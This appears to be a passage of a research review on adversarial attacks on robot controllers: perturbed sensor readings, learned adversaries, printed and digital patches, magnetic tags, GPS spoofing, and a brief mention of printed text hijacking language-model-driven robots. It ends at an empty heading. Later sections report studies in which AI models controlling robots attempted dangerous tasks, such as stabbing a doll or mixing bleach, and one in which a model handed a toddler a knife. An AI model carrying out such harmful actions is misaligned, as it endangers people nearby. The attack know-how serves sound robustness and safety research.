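These repeated attacks differ mainly in their objectives. One steers the policy toward the action with the lowest expected return, as estimated by the critic, a second network that many training algorithms use to predict returns. Its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates, and a finished robot can run without a critic. Zhang and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The maximal action difference attack pushes the action as far as possible from the policy's normal action, and needs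 only the policy. The Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on data from the running policy. It penalizes large changes in the critic's estimates when the action changes slightly, so that the critic's gradients give a more reliable direction for the attack.

A policy can seem robust when tested with one attack but fail under another. Zhang and colleagues' simulated humanoid had an average return of 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under the attack that used the original critic. With the same ε, the maximal action difference attack cut its return to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa cut it to 1,036.

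### Attacks timed to critical moments

An attacker can interfere only at the steps where a wrong action is likely to do the most harm. In Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away but can lose the point when it is close. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions exceeded a threshold, because a policy that strongly prefers one action is usually in a situation where the choice matters. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. The attacker has to know the policy's preferences to choose when to attack, and its parameters to calculate how to alter its input.

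*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two ways to attack even less often. The critical point attack uses knowledge of the task to find the most damaging moment. The antagonist attack trains a second agent to decide when to interfere and which wrong action to cause. According to the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the critical point attack needed one step in a driving simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. The antagonist attack needed fewer than five steps in four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

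Such brief attacks would be harder to carry out on a robot whose sensor readings cannot change abruptly. Under the rate limit that Shi and colleagues set for ANYmal, a false tilt reading could reach only 1.2° in four time steps, and ANYmal stayed upright with errors of up to 2°.

### Steering a policy to a chosen behaviour

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer a policy into a chosen game state. They trained a model to predict future video frames, used it to plan actions that would reach that state, and altered the current frame so that the policy took the first of those actions. They then planned again from the new state. When the target was less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the model's predictions were less accurate. The attack requires a good model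 of the game as well as the policy's parameters.

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gave the policy a new reward instead of a target state. The researchers trained a network to alter the images seen by Pong agents that had learned to win, so that the agents instead aimed the ball at the middle fifth of the opponent's side. They state that their attacker needs gradients from the agent during training, the environment in which the agent learned, control of its input stream, considerable computing power, and an agent that does not change afterwards.

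A behaviour such as "walk toward the person" is hard to describe with a hand-written reward. In *RAT* (2024), Bai, Liu and colleagues learn the reward from human judgements instead. People choose which of two short clips is closer to what the attacker wants, and their choices are used to train an "intention policy" that behaves that way. An adversary then learns to alter the target's observations so that the target's actions match those of the intention policy. The attacker does not need to know the target's original reward. In simulated robot tasks, this method produced the chosen behaviours more effectively than earlier attacks.

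### Learned adversaries and simulated walking robots

Most gradient attacks choose the change that looks worst for the robot at the current step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call these attacks myopic because they may stop the robot from taking its best action now but miss a chance to lead it into a trap later. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, so a learned adversary like the one in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* can plan ahead without access to the policy's parameters.

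Such an adversary is difficult to train when there are many readings. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111, so the adversary must learn to make 111 changes at every step. Sun and colleagues split the task between two components. A "director" learns which way to push the robot's action, and an "actor" calculates the change in the observation, within ε, that pushes it furthest in that direction. Ant has only eight motors, so the director has much less to learn. However, the actor needs the policy's parameters.

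The table shows the average return over 50 episodes for policies with no special defence. The Humanoid figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Sun and colleagues. Hopper has one leg, while Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have two.

| Simulated robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
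| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers rescaled the readings to comparable ranges before applying ε, so ε does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees or metres per second. If the rescaling divides each reading by its standard deviation, as is common, an ε of 0.15 allows an error of up to 15% of that standard deviation.

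Random noise cost the first four robots between 7% and 34% of their return. The director and actor cost them at least 82%, using changes no larger than the noise. Part of the reason is that random errors in different readings tend to cancel. Near a given observation, the change in a motor command is roughly the sum of the errors, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\Delta a\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\delta_i$$

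An adversary can choose the sign of every error so that all the weighted errors add up in the same direction. If all *n* weights are the same size *w*, the total is *n*ε*w*. Random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε typically give only ε*w*√(*n*/3), which is smaller by a factor of √(3*n*), or about 6 for Hopper's 11 readings and 18 for Ant's 111. This may help explain why random noise barely affected Ant, though it did worst under the strongest attack. Random errors also tend to cancel from one step to the next, while an adversary's need not.

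A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an agent that moves around a grid using an exactly calculated best policy, with no network. An attacker who could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one made the agent run into traps repeatedly. The best route passed close to the traps, so a small error in the reported position was enough to send the agent into one.

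Attacking policies with the same perturbation limit ε allows a fair comparison within a task, but none of the resulting returns is known to be the lowest possible. When Sun and colleagues tried a stronger attack on the Ant task with ε unchanged, the lowest known return fell from −872 to −2,580.

### Lost reward and physical harm

A lower return does not necessarily mean more danger. The Robust Sarsa attack made Ant stop moving, which left it with a small positive return, while the learned adversary made it walk backwards and earn a negative return. A robot that collapses onto someone could therefore have a higher return than one that walks backwards through an empty room.

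Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, separate from the reward, that counts violations of a safety rule. The goal of training is to find the policy that earns the highest reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked policies of this kind in simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. The robots earned reward for running fast between two boundaries or driving in a circle, and incurred a cost for crossing a boundary or, in the running tasks, for speeding.

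The maximal action difference attack reduced the reward but generally did not increase violations. In a task where a car had to drive in a circle, the attack caused fewer violations than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of performance kept the robots away from the dangerous areas.

The researchers then designed one attack that maximizes the cost and another that maximizes the reward. Training has already found the highest reward available within the safety limit, so an attack that raises the reward above that level must break the limit. For the car that had to run between boundaries, an attack with an ε of 0.05 raised the cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the car's task performance would have seen it improve.

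This does not happen in every task. For a drone flying in a circle, the same attack cut the reward from 707 to 122 and raised the cost from 4.6 to 20. Both attacks use the policy's own critics, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

### An attacker who has only recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker could do without access to the critics or any other part of the controller. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying, which contain observations and actions but not the safety rule. It cannot see the controller's parameters or try out inputs on the controller, but it can practise beforehand in an environment that matches the task.

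The attacker builds three models. A surrogate policy learns the task in the practice environment and stands in for the unknown controller. A dynamics model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The third model stands in for the missing safety rule by learning to give low scores to observations like those in the recordings and high scores to observations like those the surrogate encounters while still learning. This relies on a safe controller avoiding certain states that a learner enters, although the two can also differ in ways unrelated to safety.

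During the attack, the program looks for the change δ that leads to the highest predicted score:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \hat c\left(f\left(o_t,\hat\pi(o_t+\delta)\right)\right)$$

Here *π̂* is the surrogate, *f* is the dynamics model and *ĉ* is the score. The dynamics model receives the true observation because the attack changes the controller's input but not the robot's position. The attacker then adds δ to the real controller's observation and relies on that controller to react as the surrogate would.

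Fan and colleagues tested one controller in each of five simulated tasks, with 50 episodes for each value of ε. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The cost is the number of steps on which the robot broke the rule.

| Task | Rule | Range of ε | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest ε | Cost at largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Stay inside the side boundaries | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
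| CarRun | Stay in the corridor and below the speed limit | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Stay in the corridor and below the speed limit | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | Stay inside the side boundaries | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | Stay at or below 10 km/h | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

At the largest ε, the robots in CarRun and DroneRun broke the rule for about 85% of a full-length episode. The MetaDrive car broke it for about 12 steps, or just over 1% of the maximum length. In this study ε applies to the raw readings, so its values cannot be compared with those for the walking robots.

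Total cost can also fall as an attack does more damage, because episodes that end early stop adding violations. In DroneCircle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the violation rate from 0.092 to 0.264 per step and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Within that range, total cost fell from 55 at an ε of 0.05 to 43 at 0.10.

Task performance was a poor warning sign in MetaDrive, where the return was 256.5 without an attack and at least 246.7 under attack. In DroneRun, the return rose from 829 to 964 as the attacks got stronger, although both figures were below the 1,137 earned without an attack.

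The researchers compared their method with two kinds of random noise, two attacks that use the controller's gradients, and Liu and colleagues' two critic-based attacks. Their method caused more violations than either kind of noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and ε. In 7 of those 12, including all three values of ε in MetaDrive, it also beat both critic-based attacks.

The three exceptions were CarRun at the smallest ε and DroneRun at the two smallest. In DroneRun at an ε of 0.10, uniform random noise caused about 129 violations, while the attack caused only 66. When Fan and colleagues optimized the same score using the real controller's gradients, they caused 267. The score was evidently a useful target, so the attack probably fell short because the surrogate reacted differently from the real controller.

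To check whether the score mattered, they also trained it on shuffled labels, so that it could not distinguish the recordings from the learner's behaviour. With the real controller's gradients and an ε of 0.10, the genuine score caused more violations than the shuffled one in all four car and drone tasks. In CarCircle, for example, it caused 101 violations, compared with 53 for the shuffled score.

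The attack also worked with recordings from a different controller. Fan and colleagues tried 11 pairings in which the recordings came from a controller trained separately for the same task. The median cost was 1.03 times that produced by the target's own recordings. Keeping a controller's logs secret may therefore offer little protection if someone has published recordings of a similar one.

These extra tests also suggest that the attack is less dependable than the main results imply. With the target's own recordings, it beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions, compared with 25 of 33 with another controller's recordings. In CarRun, where training examples of violations are rare, the attacker sometimes couldn't get a usable score from the target's own recordings.

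The attack is "black-box" only in the sense that the attacker does not see inside the controller. The attacker must still be able to read every observation as it arrives and change any number in it before the controller acts. The practice environment matched the real task, and the researchers did not test what happens when the two behave differently.

### From a simulated attack to a real one

Nearly all of these experiments assume that the attacker can change the policy's input. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, call such access impractical in many real applications. They instead train another agent in the same environment, such as an opponent in a simulated sumo match, to move in ways that lead the target into mistakes.

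Using one ε for every reading is another simplification, because a joint encoder and a tilt estimate are not equally easy to falsify. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes giving each reading its own limit, which can vary with the robot's state, and tests the idea on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

A change that reaches the sensor may be altered before it reaches the policy. If a robot averages its last ten readings, an error that flips between +ε and −ε at every step cancels out, and independent random errors shrink by a factor of about three. A constant error passes through at full size after ten steps. Filtering would therefore defeat some simulated attacks but not a slow, steady one, and it also delays the robot's reaction to real changes. The robot's mass and motors smooth out rapid commands in a similar way. An adversary trained in a simulator may also have learned to exploit errors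 in how the simulator handles contact between the feet and the ground, which would not help it against a real robot.

The experiments also do not measure how often such failures would occur in use. In every attacked episode, the attacker was present and had the access the attack required. Estimating accidents per year from the 85% violation rate would require knowing how often someone would attempt an attack, how often they would get that access, and how often a person would be close enough to be hurt.

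## Attack experiments on physical robots

An attack that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Shi and colleagues tested this by running the same learned adversary against a simulated and a real ANYmal. They then trained the walking policy to resist such attacks and attacked it again. Other researchers have put printed patches in front of a toy robot, placed magnetic tags near robots' touch sensors, and altered the camera images that reach robot arms.

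### The attack on ANYmal

Shi and colleagues based their adversary's limits on experience with robots in the field, so that it could cause only the kinds of trouble a working robot might meet.

| What the adversary could change | Largest change | Used on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| Turning command | 0.5 rad/s (about 29° a second) | Yes |
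| Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | 3° each | Yes |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | No |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit in one 0.02-second step. A speed command could therefore go from 0.5 metres a second forward to the same speed backward in 0.4 seconds, which is abrupt but possible for a person with a joystick. The force on the feet, about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot, simulated stumbles and slips. The researchers left this force out of the attack on the real robot because they could not reproduce it accurately on hardware.

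An adversary trained without further restrictions tended to jump between the largest positive and negative values, which real estimation errors rarely do. The researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes, and the smoother adversary still made the robot fall.

Adversaries were also trained in simulation with every combination of the three kinds of interference: false readings, commands and forces. None of the three toppled the robot alone within these limits, but any two together did. Pairing false readings with forces is the most worrying for ordinary use because it needs no malicious commands. For example, a robot on a wet floor can misjudge its tilt as it slips. However, the adversary timed the two to reinforce each other, which would rarely happen by chance.

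The combined attack unbalanced the real ANYmal robot when the orientation error could reach 3° but not when it was limited to 2°. The same happened in simulation, which is good evidence that the weakness found there is real. The 2° result is less conclusive than the 3° one because the researchers searched for the smallest harmful error by scaling down the errors that the adversary produced. An adversary trained specifically for the 2° limit might have produced a different sequence of errors that unbalanced the robot.

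The researchers used motion-capture cameras to measure the robot's ordinary estimation errors, which also came close to 3°. That does not show how likely the robot is to fall by chance, because the adversary's errors responded to the robot's movements at every step and came with badly timed commands. The researchers did not measure how often ordinary errors occur in that pattern.

For safety, the researchers attacked the real robot only on flat ground. In simulation, an adversary that received the terrain heights turned the robot at the edge of a staircase before making it fall. Adversaries with other rewards overloaded a knee motor or made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs, either of which could damage the robot even if it stayed upright.

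Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of attack, with the same limits on readings and commands, against a model predictive controller, which calculates a robot's movements from a physical model instead of learning them. The attack succeeded on a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. Replacing a learned policy with a conventional controller would therefore not be enough to remove the danger.

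### What ordinary testing missed

To check whether the usual tests would have found a weakness like this, the researchers used a simpler walking policy that receives no terrain data or history of past readings. They ran these experiments entirely in simulation and pushed the robot's body instead of giving it false readings.

Four standard tests applied a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a full-strength push in a random direction every two seconds, or a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary working within the same limits made it fall every time.

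If the trials were independent, 1,000 without a fall imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a fall is at most about 0.3% per trial. This limit applies only to pushes drawn at random in the same way as in the trials, not to pushes chosen to make the robot fall.

Shi and colleagues also held a contest for 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds. After learning the system, each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction and the sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot lasted an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds under their respective attacks. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that could not see the robot's joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. Under its attack, the robot lasted an average of 1.4 seconds and rolled over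 at least 1.8 times as fast as in the volunteers' attacks.

The contest shows that a short session of expert pushing and prodding, a common way to check a walking robot, can easily miss a weakness that a learned adversary exploits in under two seconds. People might match the adversary with more practice, since the volunteers had five minutes and the adversary had practised extensively in the simulator.

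### Training against the adversary

The researchers then resumed training ANYmal's original policy in simulation, using an adversary to improve it. In 5% of cases, the adversary replaced the usual random disturbances with false readings, commands and forces of its own. They kept the share small because robots that fall too often in training can become overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the improved policy, so this was an adaptive attack and not just a replay of the old one. The new adversaries failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when they could falsify the orientation by up to 5°. The robot kept its balance during the hardware test even though an operator was also disturbing it.

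The extra training also helped with hazards that weren't part of an attack. On a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy but recovered under the improved one. In outdoor tests with the improved policy, it crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads.

Robustness often reduces ordinary performance, but here the reduction was small. The table shows the changes in average joint torque and in average error in following speed commands.

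| Terrain | Change in torque | Change in speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 N·m | +0.002 m/s |
| Rough | −1.76 N·m | −0.006 m/s |
| Stairs | +0.26 N·m | +0.008 m/s |
| Random stones | −0.26 N·m | +0.006 m/s |

These changes are far smaller than the 32 to 72% of return that Li and colleagues' simulated robots lost after training against an adversary. The two results are not directly comparable, because ANYmal's training started from an already well-trained policy and included the adversary only occasionally.

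A second experiment, with the simpler policy, gives some idea of how much confidence the failed re-attack justifies. The researchers deliberately trained this policy with pushes that came only from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it to the left. After more training against that adversary, the policy resisted leftward pushes better but was still weak against rightward ones, and a second adversary soon found this weakness. Another round of training made the policy more resistant to pushes in both directions.

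A newly trained adversary can therefore find a weakness that the last round of training missed, so its failure against ANYmal's improved policy is some evidence of robustness. But the weakness in this experiment was large and simple. Shi and colleagues note that each adversary tends to settle on one strategy even when the policy has several weaknesses, and that their method cannot guarantee finding them all. They also did not attack the terrain heights, because a learned adversary has difficulty producing so many false values at once. Those heights make up most of the policy's inputs, and the improved policy's resistance to errors in them is unknown.

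### A printed patch in front of a toy robot

The attack on ANYmal changed numbers inside the robot's software. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) instead placed a printed picture in view of the robot's camera. The robot, a small toy called Anki Vector, moved around a closed playground. A policy trained by reinforcement learning used the camera image to choose whether to go forward, turn left or turn right. During training, the policy earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for hitting anything.

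A printed patch has to mislead the policy in many successive frames without changing. Pan and colleagues first checked in a driving simulator that one fixed pattern can do this. Without an attack, the simulated car earned 571 points in its first 500 frames. When they calculated a pattern from the first 60 frames and added it to all the later ones, the car earned 27. With random noise reused in the same way, it earned 604.

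A real patch also loses some of its precision on the way to the policy. The printer cannot reproduce every colour, the camera adds noise, and nobody can mount the patch at exactly the planned position and angle. The researchers therefore looked for a pattern that would work on average across many variations:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_p\ \sum_{i,j}\ell\Big(\pi\big(T_j(o\oplus_i p)\big),\,a'\Big)$$

Here *o* with the patch symbol is the camera image with patch *p* covering region *i*, and *T* with subscript *j* is a random change in brightness, contrast or rotation. The loss ℓ is small when the policy chooses *a′*, the action that the attacker wants. The researchers set *a′* to the action that the policy rated worst.

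The researchers made one version of the patch using the policy's parameters and another using only its outputs. They mounted the patches in five positions and viewed each from 50 angles, up to 60° to either side.

| Position of patch | Success using parameters | Success using outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
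| Below | 48% | 38% |

Keeping the parameters secret protected the robot only slightly, because the black-box patch worked nearly as well as the one made with access to them. The patch's position mattered more, since moving it to one side cut its success rate by about a third or more.

The success rates appear to count individual wrong actions, not collisions. After one wrong turn, a moving robot sees the patch from a new angle, and the attack may not work again from there. The table also gives no results for an ordinary picture of the same size. Any unfamiliar object on the wall might sometimes cause errors in a policy trained in an empty playground, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern.

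### Touch and position sensors

Laskov (2026), in *Attack on a robot's hands*, describes PhantomTac, an attack on touch sensors that detect contact by measuring magnetic fields. Small magnetic tags near the robot's fingers change the field, so the robot misjudges how firmly it is holding something and may drop or crush it. Binbin Zhang and three colleagues tested the attack on a Dofbot arm and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The tags need no power or access to the robot's software, and an attacker can leave them in place unattended. Laskov gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably.

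Attackers can also target a drone's position estimate. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a policy that receives a depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. The depth image may look the same whether the destination is in front of an obstacle or behind it, so the policy uses the distance to decide whether to fly toward the obstacle or go around it. A false GPS position changes the calculated distance and direction, which can lead the drone to fly toward an obstacle that its camera shows correctly.

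The autopilot partly protects the policy. PX4, a widely used autopilot program, predicts the drone's position from its motion and compares each GPS reading with the prediction. It ignores a reading that differs too much and treats a long run of such readings as a sign of a fault or an attack. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way toward the reading:

$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x_{\text{pred}}+K\left(z-\hat x_{\text{pred}}\right)$$

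where *z* is the GPS reading and *K* sets how much the autopilot trusts it. Suppose that *K* is 0.1 and that the autopilot ignores readings more than 5 metres from its prediction. A sudden false reading 50 metres away has no effect. False readings that always stay 4 metres ahead of the prediction add 0.4 metres of error each time, or 40 metres after a hundred readings.

Jung and colleagues found that collisions were possible both with and without these checks. Their realistic version combines the navigation policy with a model of what PX4 would accept, so it is evidence about the modelled system, not about a drone in flight. It also assumes the attacker can use the drone's position and heading to work out what its depth camera sees.

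Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir attacked a driving policy for the small self-driving cars of the Duckietown teaching platform, but only in simulation, and left tests on the real cars to future work. Altering the images that the policy saw during training made it drive in circles, and tampering with its reward instead made it drive the wrong way along the road. Both attacks corrupt what the policy learns, whereas the attacks on ANYmal and the Vector robot left the trained policy unchanged.

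### How one patch can mislead a robot arm

Vision-language-action models receive far more varied images than the Vector robot's policy and have far larger networks, but a visible patch can mislead them too. The Robot Report describes VLAttack, in which a patch in the camera's view cut such a model's success rate to zero, and FreezeVLA, in which a single altered image could freeze a robot's decision-making.

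A small patch can have such a large effect because of how these networks combine information. A typical one divides an image into squares and calculates two lists of numbers for each square *i*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The key helps to determine how relevant the square is, and the value carries information about its contents. When the network works out its next movement, it compares a query *q* with every key and averages the values accordingly:

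$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

The weights always add up to 1, so when one square gains weight, the others lose it. For example, a 224 × 224-pixel image contains 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. If all have the same relevance score, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. If a patch covers four squares and raises their scores by 5, those four get about 76% of the weight, although they cover only 2% of the image. The cup that the robot is reaching for then contributes very little. Real networks repeat this calculation many times in many layers, so the effect of a patch is less regular than in this example, but in each layer, more weight for some squares still means less for the others.

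Because the patch stays in view, it also affects each new plan, so the robot has little chance to correct an earlier mistake.

*PASA-KV* (2026) tested this kind of attack on a real AgileX Piper, a six-joint robot arm. Its controller, FastWAM, is a world action model, a relative of vision-language-action models that also learns to predict how a scene will change. FastWAM received images from cameras on the robot's head and wrist. The attack targeted the pathways through which visual information influences the network's choice of actions.

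The researchers gave the arm four tasks: putting a pen in a cup, putting a carrot in a bowl, stacking bowls, and placing an object in a drawer and closing it. The arm never completed the drawer task even without an attack, so they left it out of the comparison. For the other three, they trained patches on examples from all the tasks so that the same patch would work whatever the arm was doing. With the stronger patch, which targeted five of the network's layers, the arm failed all ten attempts at each of the three.

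The attack succeeded even though the patch appeared only in the head camera's image and the wrist camera still supplied a correct view. Adding a second camera therefore helps only if the network can detect that one view is unreliable and act on the other.

The researchers used a real robot but added the patch digitally to the head camera's image each time the arm planned its next movements. The trials therefore did not test whether the patch would still work after printing, in shadow or from an awkward viewing angle. Pan and colleagues' printed patch was exposed to these conditions, and it worked only about half the time from its best position. The arm trials also show that one patch can work across several tasks, but they do not test whether it would transfer to a different model. An attacker who cannot obtain the robot's own network would depend on such transfer.

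UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes how printed words can also mislead a robot whose model reads text. This attack works because the model treats the words as instructions, whereas a patch doesn't have to mean anything to work.

### General-purpose models with blurred or false images

Some robot arms now take directions from general-purpose AI models, which can refuse an instruction that looks dangerous, but this depends on the model seeing what is in front of the robot. RoboSpoof, a study by the robot-testing group Robocurve, examined what happens when the model cannot see this.

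*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says the researchers gave five models control of a real two-armed robot. The models were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received images from three cameras, chose a movement, and then received new images. None of them is a controller trained by reinforcement learning for a particular robot, so the results do not directly apply to policies like ANYmal's.

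The model should have refused all five tasks: stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, lowering a power socket into water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia, and making someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The researchers ran 300 trials each with clear, blurred and false images. The false images showed the doll and the socket as apples, the toaster as a saucepan, and the dangerous bottles with the labels of ordinary drinks, while the real objects stayed in place.

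The models attempted the task in 81 trials (27%) with clear images, 263 (88%) with blurred images, and 291 (97%) with false images. In the stabbing task, they made an attempt in 85% of trials with blurred images and in every trial with the false image.

Gemini was the most cautious model when the images were blurred, attempting the task in 45% of trials, compared with 97 to 100% for the others. With false images, it attempted the task in 85% of trials. If the trials were divided evenly, each model had 60 in each condition, so Gemini made 51 attempts with false images and the other four models made the remaining 240, attempting the task in every trial.

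The false images produced the highest figure, which is also the least surprising. If the image shows an apple, the model has no reason to refuse to cut it, and better judgement would not help unless something else revealed the deception. The results for blurred images are more informative because a model can detect the blur and stop or ask for a better view, but in most trials the models went ahead. A dirty lens or poor lighting can have a similar effect without an attacker.

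These are counts of attempts, not injuries. The bottles and cups were empty and the socket had no power. Another AI model judged whether the robot had attempted the task in each trial, and the researchers did not separately check where the objects ended up. The counts may therefore include trials in which the robot would have missed the doll or spilled the drink.

The 27% figure for clear images is not a stable baseline either. In RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve study, three AI systems controlling two-armed robots received requests for five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so differences in the tasks, wording or scoring probably matter a great deal.

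A related experiment suggests that these models can misread a scene even when nobody interferes with the images. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first described in writing and then simulated with the model controlling a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions, but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so that rate does not predict how often this would happen in a home.

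### What the hardware trials can establish

The table includes only trials on physical robots.

| Robot | Controller | Altered input | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | Walking policy trained by reinforcement learning | False orientation of up to 3° and hostile speed commands, added in software | Number not stated | Lost balance at 3° but not at 2° |
| ANYmal | The same policy after training against an adversary | False orientation of up to 5°, with extra disturbances by an operator | Number not stated | Kept its balance |
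| Anki Vector | Navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning | Printed patch | 5 positions, 50 viewing angles | Patch succeeded in 29–55% of cases |
| AgileX Piper arm | FastWAM world action model | Patch added to one camera's image in software | 10 for each of 3 tasks | No task completed |
| Dofbot arm and Unitree G1 | Not stated | Magnetic tags near touch sensors | Number not stated | No success rate given |
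| Two-armed robot | Five general-purpose models | Blurred or false camera images | 300 with each | 263 attempts when blurred, 291 when false, 81 when clear |

Only the printed patch and the magnetic tags reached the robot through the physical world. In the other experiments, the researchers altered the data after the sensors had produced it. Those experiments show that the altered data makes a real robot behave incorrectly, so the effect does not depend on errors in the simulator. They do not show that an outsider could alter the data.

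A single failure proves that a weakness exists, so ANYmal's loss of balance is strong evidence even though Shi and colleagues do not say how many times they ran the test. Without that number, the improved policy's success is not strong evidence. If a robot completes ten attacked runs without falling, its chance of falling in each run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a fall, and the result would apply only to the adversary and floor tested.

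Comparisons need more trials than single demonstrations. If an arm attempts a task ten times with a patch and ten times without, and never succeeds with the patch, it must succeed at least five times without it for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The three tasks together provide stronger evidence than any one of them, but all 30 attacked attempts used the same patch, arm and set of scenes.

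RoboSpoof has the most trials, with 300 in each condition, and chance alone cannot explain a rise from 81 attempts to 263. However, the trials covered only five tasks, with about 12 repetitions for each model and task. More repetitions would make the percentages for these tasks more precise but would reveal little about other tasks.

The outcomes also differ too much to rank the robots by danger. An arm that fails its task by leaving a carrot on the table may hurt nobody, while a robot as heavy as ANYmal could injure someone by falling on them. Shi and colleagues stopped their test before the robot hit the floor, and the other trials did not measure how fast or how hard a robot might strike a person. Estimating injury from any of these failures would require those measurements.

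## What has been seen in deployed robots and vehicles

In every hardware trial described so far, researchers attacked robots they controlled themselves. There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately altering the observations of a reinforcement-learning controller in normal use. The closest evidence comes from tests on commercial cars, interference with satellite navigation, and software flaws that let outsiders take over robots.

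### Where researchers have looked

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no publicly documented major cyberattack on a humanoid robot when they wrote *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*. They searched four academic databases for papers published between 2015 and 2025 on the security of humanoid, social and service robots. They found 530, analysed 89 and sorted the attacks into 39 types.

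Two later reviews cover robots that run on large AI models. Gong and colleagues last updated their collection of papers in June 2026. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gathered 58 records of attacks up to 15 August. They warn that counts of papers measure researchers' interest, not how often attacks happen.

All three reviews draw on research literature, so they could easily miss an incident that appeared only in accident records, such as the AI Incident Database or an automated-vehicle maker's crash reports to the US road-safety regulator. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than a search of those records would provide.

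Investigators might also fail to recognize an attack. After a fall, the robot's log would contain the false tilt reading but not the true tilt. Unless a camera or a second sensor recorded the same moment, investigators could mistake the false reading for an ordinary estimation error.

### Road signs and commercial cars

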